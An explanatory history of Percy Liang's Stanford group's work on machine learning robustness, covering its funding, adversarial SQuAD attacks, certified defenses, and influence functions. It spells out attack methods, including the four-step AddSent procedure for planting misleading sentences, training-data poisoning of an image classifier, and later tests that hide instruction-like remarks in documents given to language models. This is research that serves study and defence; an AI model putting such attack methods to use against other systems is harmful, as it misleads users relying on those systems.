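# Percy Liang's Stanford group and its research on machine learning robustness, 2016 to 2021

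## The research group, its funding and the problem it studied

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on machine learning and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2011, and became known for his work on semantic parsing, which converts ordinary sentences into logical formulas that a computer can execute. Between 2016 and 2021, he and his students studied why machine learning models that score very well on standard tests fail when conditions change. In a 2024 podcast interview, Imbue's *Percy Liang, Stanford*, he described systems that topped the leaderboards, some with scores above human level, but "just fell apart" outside the domain they had trained on.

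Five of Liang's doctoral students did much of the work. Robin Jia and Liang built an adversarial version of SQuAD, a widely used reading comprehension test for machines. Aditi Raghunathan and Jacob Steinhardt worked with Liang on certified defenses, which come with a proof that attacks of a stated kind cannot push a model's error above a given value. Pang Wei Koh wrote the group's paper on influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training examples that most affected it. He later led the work on concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts and then use them to predict the final label. Shiori Sagawa led the work on group DRO, a training method that minimizes a model's loss on the group in the data where that loss is highest. She and Koh also led WILDS, a benchmark of data from hospitals, wildlife cameras and other real settings.

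### What a test score measures

A machine learning model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, developers collect examples with known answers and choose a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer to an example gets worse. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the standard definition. If z₁ to zₙ are the training examples and θ stands for the parameters, the empirical risk is the average loss,

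(1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)],

and training searches for the θ that makes this average as small as possible. Hence the name empirical risk minimization, or ERM, for ordinary training. Developers then score the model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but play no part in training. The share it gets right is its standard test accuracy.

Testing a model on held-out data reveals whether it has memorized its training examples, but not whether it has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the held-out examples too. *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an overview of Stanford's research by its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), illustrates this with a photograph of a white dog in front of ocean waves. A model that answers "dog" because of the dog's pixels is behaving reasonably, but one that relies on the waves may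 also answer "dog" for a picture of an empty sea.

A model can score well on a standard test without recognizing the objects it is supposed to classify. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, with 95% of the dogs on a beach and every cat indoors. A model that detects only surf could classify 95% of the dogs and all of the cats correctly, for a standard test accuracy of 97.5%. The link between surf and dogs is a spurious correlation, which predicts the label in this collection but may not hold elsewhere.

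Averaging makes the problem worse because the inland dogs make up only 2.5% of the photographs. A model can get every one of them wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, so getting them right improves the average very little. Stanford HAI describes a 2018 paper by Tatsunori Hashimoto, Liang and two colleagues that makes the same point about people. Small groups weigh little in the average loss, and repeated rounds of ERM can shrink a minority's share of the data.

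Such a model can fail in two quite different ways, the first of which involves an attacker. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model errs although the correct answer has not changed, such as a beach photograph with every pixel changed by an amount too small to see. Because "too small to see" is hard to define formally, researchers commonly substitute a small fixed limit on the change to each pixel. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) described the image classifiers of the time as highly accurate on standard benchmarks but close to zero in accuracy under small adversarial changes. Standard test accuracy does not reveal this weakness, because ordinary held-out photographs practically never contain the particular pattern of changes that an attacker would search for.

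Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives once deployed, as when customers in the mountains use the dog detector. It can happen without an adversary. In the abstract for a 2024 University of Waterloo talk, *Distributionally Robust Machine Learning*, Sagawa describes the two usual forms. A model can fail on a subpopulation, such as a demographic group, or in a domain absent from its training data, such as a new hospital. Such cases are common in medicine. Koh and Liang note that different hospitals serve different populations, so a model trained on one population can do poorly on another.

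Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change, whether because an attacker alters them or because the model is used somewhere new, such as another hospital. The two kinds of change call for different evidence. Once researchers have specified what an attacker may do, robustness to that attacker is a mathematical property of the model, and they can try to prove it. They cannot list in advance everything that may differ at another hospital, so they have to collect data there or build the model so that a person can see what it relies on.

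### The grants and the case for safety

Much of the group's work on robustness would count as ordinary machine learning research. It also drew funding from people worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and Liang himself argued that the work was connected to those dangers.

The earliest of the grants was the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, for $255,160. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Liang's project summary starts from the premise that safe deployment has to rest on assumptions that are well understood, realistic and open to empirical test, and it names three barriers:

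- Existing methods fit the observable outputs in the training data. A self-driving system could do well on validation tests without any grasp of the human values behind the outputs it imitates.
- Existing methods assume one specified set of test conditions, so developers can say little about a fundamentally new setting. A car that drives well in most weather may drive arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster.
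- Most systems cannot detect that their assumptions have failed, and "will happily continue to predict and act" on inputs far outside their scope.

The barrier about test conditions is essentially distribution shift, though it isn't called that. The barrier about values is a considerably more ambitious problem, and the surf detector is only a mild example of it.

Liang's technical plan was to train models for the worst case within a "safe" family of possible test distributions instead of for a single one, to use statistical moments to infer the hidden process behind the labels, and to run checks during operation that would trigger a fallback when assumptions failed. Group DRO recognizably develops the worst-case idea, but none of the group's best-known robustness papers does the same for the moment-based methods.

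Early results were mostly about detecting failures. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists a paper by Fereshte Khani and colleagues on a system that maps questions to logical formulas and is guaranteed either to answer correctly or to abstain. The guarantee holds only under the paper's modeling assumptions, but the method worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. Kumar also lists a June 2016 workshop in New York, "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", where participants discussed attacks on training and test data and recommended using a "red team" to corrupt data deliberately. Liang thought a research community was forming around these questions. Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions, from a year later, also acknowledges a Future of Life award.

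Abstention was also central to Liang's interview with the institute. In *Transparent and Interpretable AI* (Marquart 2018), he called average accuracy "not a good interface for AI safety" and asked what anyone is supposed to do with a system that is 80 percent reliable. The number does not tell a user which answers to trust. If somebody asks how many painkillers to take, he would rather the system admit that it does not know than guess. He also wanted bystanders to be able to predict what a system will do. A pedestrian has some idea of what a human driver will do next, and needs a similar sense of what a self-driving car will do. He told Marquart that simulations are good for controlled experiments and quick iteration, but that "there is no substitute for applying it to real life".

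The larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which had already helped to fund the Future of Life Institute's program alongside Elon Musk. In March 2017 it gave Liang $25,000 to free up time for him to help decide whether a much larger grant made sense, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*. It concluded that one did, and according to its *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, it granted $1,337,600 from July 2017 to July 2021, or roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year, for about three graduate students and about 20% of Liang's research time.

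The funder made several grants to leading AI researchers with the same three aims: to build a pipeline of younger researchers, to make progress on technical problems, and to establish AI safety as a research field. Liang proposed to start with some of four topics: robustness to adversarial attacks, verifying that a system's implementation is correct, detecting what a model doesn't know, and specifying a system's goals in natural language. Only the first corresponds closely to the papers for which the group became known. The list does not name distribution shift, a major subject of the group's later work, although the earlier Future of Life proposal had mentioned it near the beginning.

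The terms of the funding allowed for that drift. Open Philanthropy recorded disagreements with Liang over which problems and approaches mattered most, attributed them largely to differing intuitions, and chose not to fix the agenda in advance. Daniel Dewey, the program officer, had at first doubted one line of Liang's research but had already come to see its value. Two technical advisors read the proposal and recommended funding it, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of parts of it. Open Philanthropy thought that if it did not renew the funding, the most likely reason would be that Liang had found alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) a poor fit for himself or his students.

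According to the funder, Liang thought researchers could make progress on these topics that experiments would verify. He also thought the general principles they found were "reasonably likely" to bear on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though the funder conceded that this would be much harder to evaluate. Researchers could measure whether a defense stopped an attack on an image classifier, but no experiment of the period could show that stopping it would make a far more capable system safer. Liang's argument did not rest entirely on that claim, because he also expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to the larger risks, and so to draw more and better researchers to them.

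Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a further $1.5 million over three years for research on AI safety and alignment under Liang. It hoped the grant would lead to technical progress and, again, bring younger researchers into the field. The renewal date, November 2021, comes from a later grant notice reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The renewal suggests that the funder was satisfied, but its short announcement contains no assessment of the first four years.

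### Where the students went

Four of the five students now hold academic posts and train researchers of their own. Jia spent time at Facebook AI Research and is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, according to USC Dornsife's *Robin Jia, Ph.D*. The name of his ALLeGRo Lab there includes generalization and robustness. Koh is at the University of Washington and works on the theory and practice of reliable machine learning, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Pang Wei Koh*. Raghunathan finished her doctorate in 2021, went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher and then started a group at Carnegie Mellon. Open Philanthropy is among that group's funders, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, and had earlier given her a fellowship.

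Steinhardt worked at OpenAI, became a professor at Berkeley and in October 2024 launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* describes as building open-source tools for analyzing AI systems. Sagawa went into industry and lists OpenAI as the current employer in *Shiori Sagawa*.

By a simple count this is a very good return, but the dates give reason not to credit all of it to the grant. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda, before Open Philanthropy's money reached Stanford. The five also wrote the group's most successful papers, so they are not a random sample of its students, and the funder never named the three it expected to support. Most of them describe their field as robust or reliable machine learning, and only Steinhardt's biography mentions alignment. Whether the others count as safety researchers depends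 on whether one accepts the second step of Liang's argument.

### The change of subject in 2021

On 18 August 2021 Stanford announced the Center for Research on Foundation Models, with Liang as director and more than 175 researchers from over ten departments. Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) defines foundation models as models trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was a prominent example.

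GPT-3 was also the reason for the move. It had been trained only to predict the next word, yet it could answer questions, translate and summarize. Liang told Imbue that he could have gone on breaking systems "in all sorts of different ways" but no longer thought that was the most interesting work. He wanted to understand the new models, use them and study their effects on society, at a time when industry had most of the resources needed to build them.

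In a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, Liang said that years of showing how broken models were had left him a skeptic, and that he made the switch "with reluctance". Those years had also made him "very pessimistic" about ever getting completely robust guarantees for large models. He still refused to accept that human fallibility excused the models' failures, because computers are already far more reliable than people in many respects and he wanted AI to meet that standard.

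## Attacks on models and proofs that attacks must fail

A model's worst-case error is the share of test inputs for which at least one alteration permitted to an attacker leaves the model with a wrong answer. There are usually far too many alterations to try them all, so researchers use attacks to bound the error from below and certificates to bound it from above. A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration of an input leads to a wrong answer. An attack that succeeds on 40% of inputs shows that worst-case error is at least 40%, while certificates for 30% of inputs show that it is at most 70%. A failed attack proves very little, because someone may find a better one, and an input without a certificate may still be safe.

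Liang's group worked on both sides, with the attack on reading systems in 2017 and the first certificates for image classifiers the year after.

### Distracting a reading system

The attack targeted the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions about them and highlight the answers, which produced 107,785 questions. A system receives a paragraph and a question and has to pick out the answer, which is always a run of consecutive words from the paragraph.

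The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system returns "monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so both returned words are correct (a precision of 1), but they are only two of the four words in the correct answer (a recall of 0.5). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The system's score is its average F1 over all questions, times 100.

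By 2017 the best system scored 84.7, against 91.2 for people. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) doubted that the systems understood much, because a program could do well by finding a phrase of the right type near words from the question. To test this, they added to the end of each paragraph a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't one. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

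1. A program alters the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list covering 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
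4. Five crowdworkers each correct the English, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer. AddSent tries the surviving versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

A variant called AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random instead of testing candidates on the model, so it needs no access to the model. AddAny ignores grammar and produces gibberish. It starts with ten random words and swaps them one at a time for common words or words from the question, keeping whichever most lowers the model's expected F1. This takes many queries and requires the model's probabilities for each possible answer.

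AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang developed the attack using only four of these systems, so they had not simply tuned it to the systems it was tested on. AddAny cut the average F1 of those four to 6.7.

People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 under AddSent, partly because AddSent takes the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. Under AddOneSent, which uses a single random sentence, people scored 89.2, a drop of 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems averaged 46.6, a drop of nearly 29. When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time for systems and 27.3% of the time for people.

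Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. Changing "ABC" to "NBC" altered what the sentence was about, but the reading systems still treated it as an answer to the question. An image classifier fooled by invisible pixel changes has the opposite fault, because its answer changes when nothing relevant has. Overstability also explains why the reading systems did better on short questions, where changing one of the few content words leaves little for a keyword matcher to match.

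To counter the attack, Jia and Liang retrained one system, BiDAF, with unedited AddSent sentences in its training data, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the attack, using different fake answers and putting the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end. The retrained system scored 39.2, barely above the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject AddSent's usual fake answers. A good score against an attack the model has trained on is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

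### SQuAD 2.0 and later language models

SQuAD itself was partly at fault, because every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could choose the most promising phrase without checking that it answered the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) removed that guarantee with SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, but does not name it, so the system should decline to answer.

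The best system scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people, although the same design had reached 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. A program that always declined to answer would have scored 48.9. Unlike AddSent, the new unanswerable questions stayed hard for systems that had trained on thousands of similar ones. In a sample of 100 of these questions, 7 did have an answer.

Today's language models read much better than earlier ones, and plainly irrelevant text hardly affects the average scores of the best ones. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. The average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of them. But on the worst-affected tenth of questions in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell by an average of 12.2 points after a correction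 for chance. Gains on other questions offset these losses in the overall average.

Distractors that resemble the question do far more harm than random documents. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one for each question in eleven test sets and removed any that might help. The average score of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, a 2025 model, fell from 77.8 to 48.0, whereas random documents lowered it only to 70.8. These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, but the plain average also fell, from 80.2 to 57.0. On two sets that require combining facts from several documents, the model's scores fell from 84.0 to 33.0 and from 87.3 to 37.4. On competition mathematics, it lost less than five points. The tests are too different from adversarial SQuAD to compare scores directly, but this looks very much like the weakness that AddSent exploited.

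Larger models don't always resist better, either. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid three harmless remarks that read like instructions, such as "Output as JSON", in documents that a model had to translate, edit or otherwise process. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family passed 65.97% of the tests and the largest passed 37.6%. Reasoning helped some of the larger models, but none of the leading commercial models they tried, including versions of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, was fully robust.

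Jia and Liang had to infer the cause of the errors from the pattern of mistakes. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside small open models. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", for example, lowers a model's score for "Berlin". They traced part of this effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. When they blocked the flow of information from the irrelevant text through about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, the models recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

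All of these experiments put a floor under worst-case error. A ceiling requires a proof.

### Computing a ceiling

Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to end a cycle in which each new defense stopped the known attacks and then failed against a new one. In their setting, the attacker knows the whole model and may change each pixel by at most ε. Let f(x) be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class for an image x. The model scores the correct class higher when f(x) is negative, so a certificate has to show that f stays negative for every permitted change to the image.

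This is easy for a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs. Let w₁ to w_d be the differences between the two classes' weights. Changing input i by ε moves the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the worst margin the attacker can reach is

f(x) + ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Suppose a model has three inputs with weight differences (2, −1, 0.5) and a margin of −0.5. The absolute values of the weight differences add up to 3.5. With ε = 0.1, the worst margin is −0.5 + 0.35 = −0.15, so no attack can work. With ε = 0.2, the worst margin is −0.5 + 0.7 = 0.2, and the attacker succeeds by raising the first and third inputs by 0.2 and lowering the second by the same amount. The worst margin reaches zero at ε = 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. The lower and upper bounds are equal here because the attacker can reach the upper bound.

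A neural network with one hidden layer has the margin f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx). The matrix W combines the pixels into inputs for the hidden units, σ is a nonlinear function such as one that sets negative values to zero, and v holds the differences between the two classes' weights on the hidden units. The gradient, which lists the slope of f with respect to each pixel, replaces w, but it varies from image to image. A well-known attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, uses the slopes at x. These slopes don't provide a certificate, because f may be much steeper a short distance away. Several failed defenses had flattened f at the training images but left it sharply curved right beside them.

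So Raghunathan and colleagues bound the slopes over the whole permitted region. Going from x to an altered image in a straight line, the margin cannot rise faster than the steepest slopes in the region allow:

f(altered image) ≤ f(x) + ε × max ‖∇f‖₁,

where ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes and the maximum runs over every permitted image.

Nobody can compute that maximum efficiently in general. In a two-layer network, however, the image affects the slopes only through the derivatives of σ, one for each hidden unit, and these lie between 0 and 1. The method lets them take any values s in that range, even combinations that no image would produce. It also rewrites the sum of absolute slopes as a maximum over multipliers t between −1 and 1. This leads to a quadratic program:

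max over s and t of tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s.

This problem is still hard, and it closely resembles MAXCUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The group adapted a well-known approximation for MAXCUT that uses semidefinite programming. After s is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the number 1, the multipliers t and the values s are combined into a single list y, and P is the table of all products of two entries of y. The objective is linear in P and so easy to maximize, but the requirement that P come from a single list is still hard to handle. The semidefinite relaxation replaces this requirement with two weaker conditions: no diagonal entry of P exceeds 1, and P is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀPz is never negative for any z. Every table that comes from a single list meets both conditions, so the relaxed maximum is a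 valid, though possibly loose, upper bound on the original one. The bound depends only on the network's weights, so one solution for each pair of classes works for every image.

Solving such a program at every step of training would take too long. The group used its dual instead, a minimization over new variables c. Write the objective as ⟨M, P⟩, where the matrix M contains the network's weights. Then for any choice of c,

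max ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D × λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + the sum of the positive entries of c,

where D is the length of y and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Training lowers the ordinary loss and the right-hand side together by adjusting the weights and c at once. Since the inequality holds even when c is not the best choice, each step also yields a valid certificate at almost no extra cost.

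### What the certificates proved

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack, raised the error to 15% or 16% (the paper gives both figures). PGD repeatedly steps toward higher loss and returns to the permitted region whenever it leaves. The certificate guaranteed that no permitted attack could raise the error above 35%.

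Kolter and Wong developed a certificate based on linear programming at about the same time. A network of the same size trained by their method had a better guarantee, at most 26% error, but did worse under PGD, with 22% error. Its true worst-case error was therefore between 22% and 26%, and the Stanford network's was between about 15% and 35%, so either network could have been the more robust one.

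Each bound was also nearly worthless on a network that had not been trained with it. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains why. The gradient bound covers the entire input space, but an ordinary network may have small gradients only near real images. The linear-programming bound is tight when hidden units cannot switch between on and off within the permitted region. On a typical image, 20% of the units could switch in the network trained for that bound, compared with 75% in the network trained for the gradient bound. Training pushes a network toward weights that make its own bound tight, so a poor certificate for any other network may only mean that the bound is loose.

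Their new relaxation works for networks of any depth that use ReLU units, which output z = max(x, 0). That rule is equivalent to three conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. The third makes z either 0 or x, and the first two ensure it is the larger. The conditions involve at most products of two variables, so the table of products can express them for every layer. The table also links the hidden units to one another, whereas the linear program bounds each separately. The results below are for 1,000 test digits at ε = 0.1.

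| Network | Error under PGD | Gradient bound | Linear-programming bound | New semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained with the gradient bound | 15% | 35% | 97% | 20% |
| Two layers, trained with the linear-programming bound | 18% | 93% | 22% | 20% |
| Four layers, trained against PGD | 9% | does not apply | 100% | 18% |

The first network is the one from the earlier paper. The proven upper bound on its error under attack fell from 35% to 20% without retraining, so most of the original gap between attack and certificate had come from the proof rather than the network. The four-layer network is perhaps the more important case, because it was trained without a certificate. Certification took about 25 minutes of computation per digit. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, were too large for the available solvers, although Tjeng and Tedrake were already certifying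 some of them by exact search.

### Beyond small pixel changes

Even a perfect certificate of this kind rules out only small changes to pixels. The group conceded in the second 2018 paper that many successful attacks make inconspicuous but clearly visible changes, and that in language an attacker can rewrite a sentence and keep its meaning. Yet the paper calls guarantees against small changes "sufficient but not necessary" for robustness in the real world, which is hard to reconcile with those examples. The group's better argument is that the problem was unsolved even in this simple setting, and that the mathematics also applies to any attack whose limits can be written as linear or quadratic constraints.

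The group soon tried a different method of certifying language models. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar word. The median review has 10³¹ possible versions. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so they drew the smallest box containing the numbers for a word and all its substitutes, then used the box's upper and lower limits to calculate limits for each layer of the network in turn. If the correct label scores highest everywhere within the final limits, no combination of substitutions can change the answer.

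A convolutional network trained to keep those limits tight classified 75.0% of reviews correctly under a strong search for damaging substitutions. The certificate guaranteed 74.2%, so the network's true worst-case accuracy lay between those two figures. Under the same attack, an ordinary network classified 7.9% correctly, and one trained on random substitutions 35.2%. Training for the guarantee lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The guarantee covered only substitutions, so it did not protect against inserted sentences, the only kind of change AddSent makes.

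*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) used another method to raise certified accuracy on the same film reviews to 76.45%. It also found the box method unusable on BERT, a 2018 language model, because the limits widen exponentially with each layer. The 2026 experiments on distracting text measured scores on far larger models but did not establish an upper bound on worst-case error.

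## Experiments that change the training data or the model's concepts

A certificate puts an upper bound on how much an attacker can raise a model's error, but it does not explain the model's answers. Koh and Liang worked on two ways to explain them. Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if one example were removed from its training data. Concept bottleneck models let a person change one of the model's intermediate judgments, such as whether an x-ray shows a bone spur, and see whether the final answer changes.

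### Estimating the effect of one training example

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, train again and compare the two models. With 55,000 examples, that means 55,000 training runs. Koh and Liang took a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. They reduced the example's weight in the average loss by a tiny amount, worked out how fast the best parameters would move, and extended that rate in a straight line until the weight reached zero. For an example z out of n, removal gives

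change in θ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how quickly the loss on z changes with each parameter. The gradients of all the examples cancel out at the minimum of the average loss, so removing z upsets this balance and the parameters move. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The parameters barely shift in directions where it curves sharply, because even a small move there greatly increases the loss on the other examples, but they shift a long way in directions where it is nearly flat.

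Estimating the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the formula. If the loss is half the squared distance, (z − θ)²/2, the best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the estimate by −6/4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The prediction falls short because H still includes the curvature of the removed example. For a mean, the shortfall is 1/n of the true change, which is 25% here and 0.1% with 1,000 examples.

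Multiplying by the gradient for a test example turns the change in parameters into a change in test loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse on the test example, so z was helpful. Similarity alone is a poor substitute for this calculation. In a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving H out of the calculation made every training 7 look helpful for classifying a test 7, although many were harmful.

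H is difficult to work with because of its size: for a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out or inverting it by solving Hs = ∇L(z_test, θ) for the vector s. Software can multiply H by any vector v by calculating how the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction of v, which takes about as long as calculating a gradient. So they started with a guess for s, multiplied it by H, compared the result with ∇L(z_test, θ), corrected the guess and repeated. They could then use the same s for every training example.

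They checked the estimates against actual retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. They also tested a small convolutional network whose training had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose H no longer met the formula's assumptions. After they added a small constant to the diagonal of H, which is called damping, the predictions for the 100 most influential examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual changes. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters instead of from scratch, and critics later raised both points.

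### What influence functions are good for

Koh and Liang tested the method on a fault they had created. Their training data on diabetic patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after discharge. They removed 20 children who had not returned, leaving three who had and one who had not. The model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then calculated the influence of each training example on the prediction for one misclassified child. The four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential examples.

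In a second test, they flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam dataset, then ranked the emails by how much the loss on each would rise if it were left out of training. Checking labels in that order repaired the dataset with fewer checks than checking them at random or from highest loss to lowest.

Influence can also reveal differences between models that a standard test misses. Two classifiers recognized the same photograph of a fish. One had relied on training images with similar pixels, while the other had learned the distinctive look of a clownfish, and some of the training images that helped it most were of dogs.

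The method also revealed a weakness in a classifier trained on 1,800 images of dogs and fish. For 335 of the 591 test images (57%), an imperceptible change to a single training image could flip the prediction, with a separate change for each test image. Unlike the adversarial examples in the previous section, this attack leaves the image being classified unaltered.

### Doubts about the estimates

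Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change to the training data, but someone comparing hospitals would want to know the effect of removing all of one hospital's patients, which is a larger change. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data from five datasets and retrained logistic regression models each time. The estimates were often far off, and usually too small, but they put the groups in nearly the right order, with Spearman rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.99.

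The example of the mean shows how both can be true. If any quarter of the numbers is removed, the formula predicts three-quarters of the true change, so it still ranks groups of equal size correctly. Koh and colleagues could prove a comparable relation for models like theirs only in restricted cases, and they constructed counterexamples to it. Researchers still can't fully explain why the rankings are so accurate on real data. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) added a correction for interactions between examples in a group. The correction greatly improved estimates for linear models, but neither the original formula nor the corrected one gave good estimates for deep networks.

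Influence estimates for single examples can also be inaccurate in deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the estimates with the results of retraining for the 40 most influential examples. On MNIST, the correlation for the test digit with the highest loss was 0.95 in a small network like Koh and Liang's and 0.24 in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Training the small network without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, reduced its correlation to 0.41. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation stayed above 0.6 in several deep networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs.

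On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But retraining was an unreliable standard of comparison there, because two more rounds of training on all the images changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of removing a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that this is largely a mismatch of questions. They traced the gap between estimates and retraining to five sources, three of which account for most of it:

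- A deep network retrained from scratch can end up with very different parameters, whereas the formula describes a small move away from the existing ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their old values.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining changes the network partly because it trains for longer, whatever example is missing.

The straight-line extrapolation and the approximate solution for s matter much less. On this account, the estimates describe how a network would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their current values. Bae and colleagues computed that change directly for five networks on MNIST. The influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with it, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch.

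The substitute question is good enough for finding mislabeled examples. It is less useful to an author who seeks payment by arguing that a model could not have produced some text without their book, because that claim depends on what the model would produce if it were retrained without the book.

### Influence functions in large language models

Large language models have so many parameters that researchers have to approximate H, and the results are mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier attempts. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues, the first to apply the method at this scale, found that it mostly responded to surface features of the text. In 2025 Ruis and colleagues tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on factual questions. Documents supporting the answer were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

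Sindlinger and colleagues used small GPT-2-style models to check whether the model had learned the fact or rule from the documents in question, which none of the earlier work had done. They trained one model on a full text collection and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then took cases that only the first model got right and looked at which sentences the method ranked as most influential.

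Up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern for sentences like "There are few cars", where "all" would be ungrammatical in place of "few". The figure was at most 30% for "himself" and "herself", although a plain keyword search scored 100%. It was at most 35% for facts, such as which city is Poland's capital.

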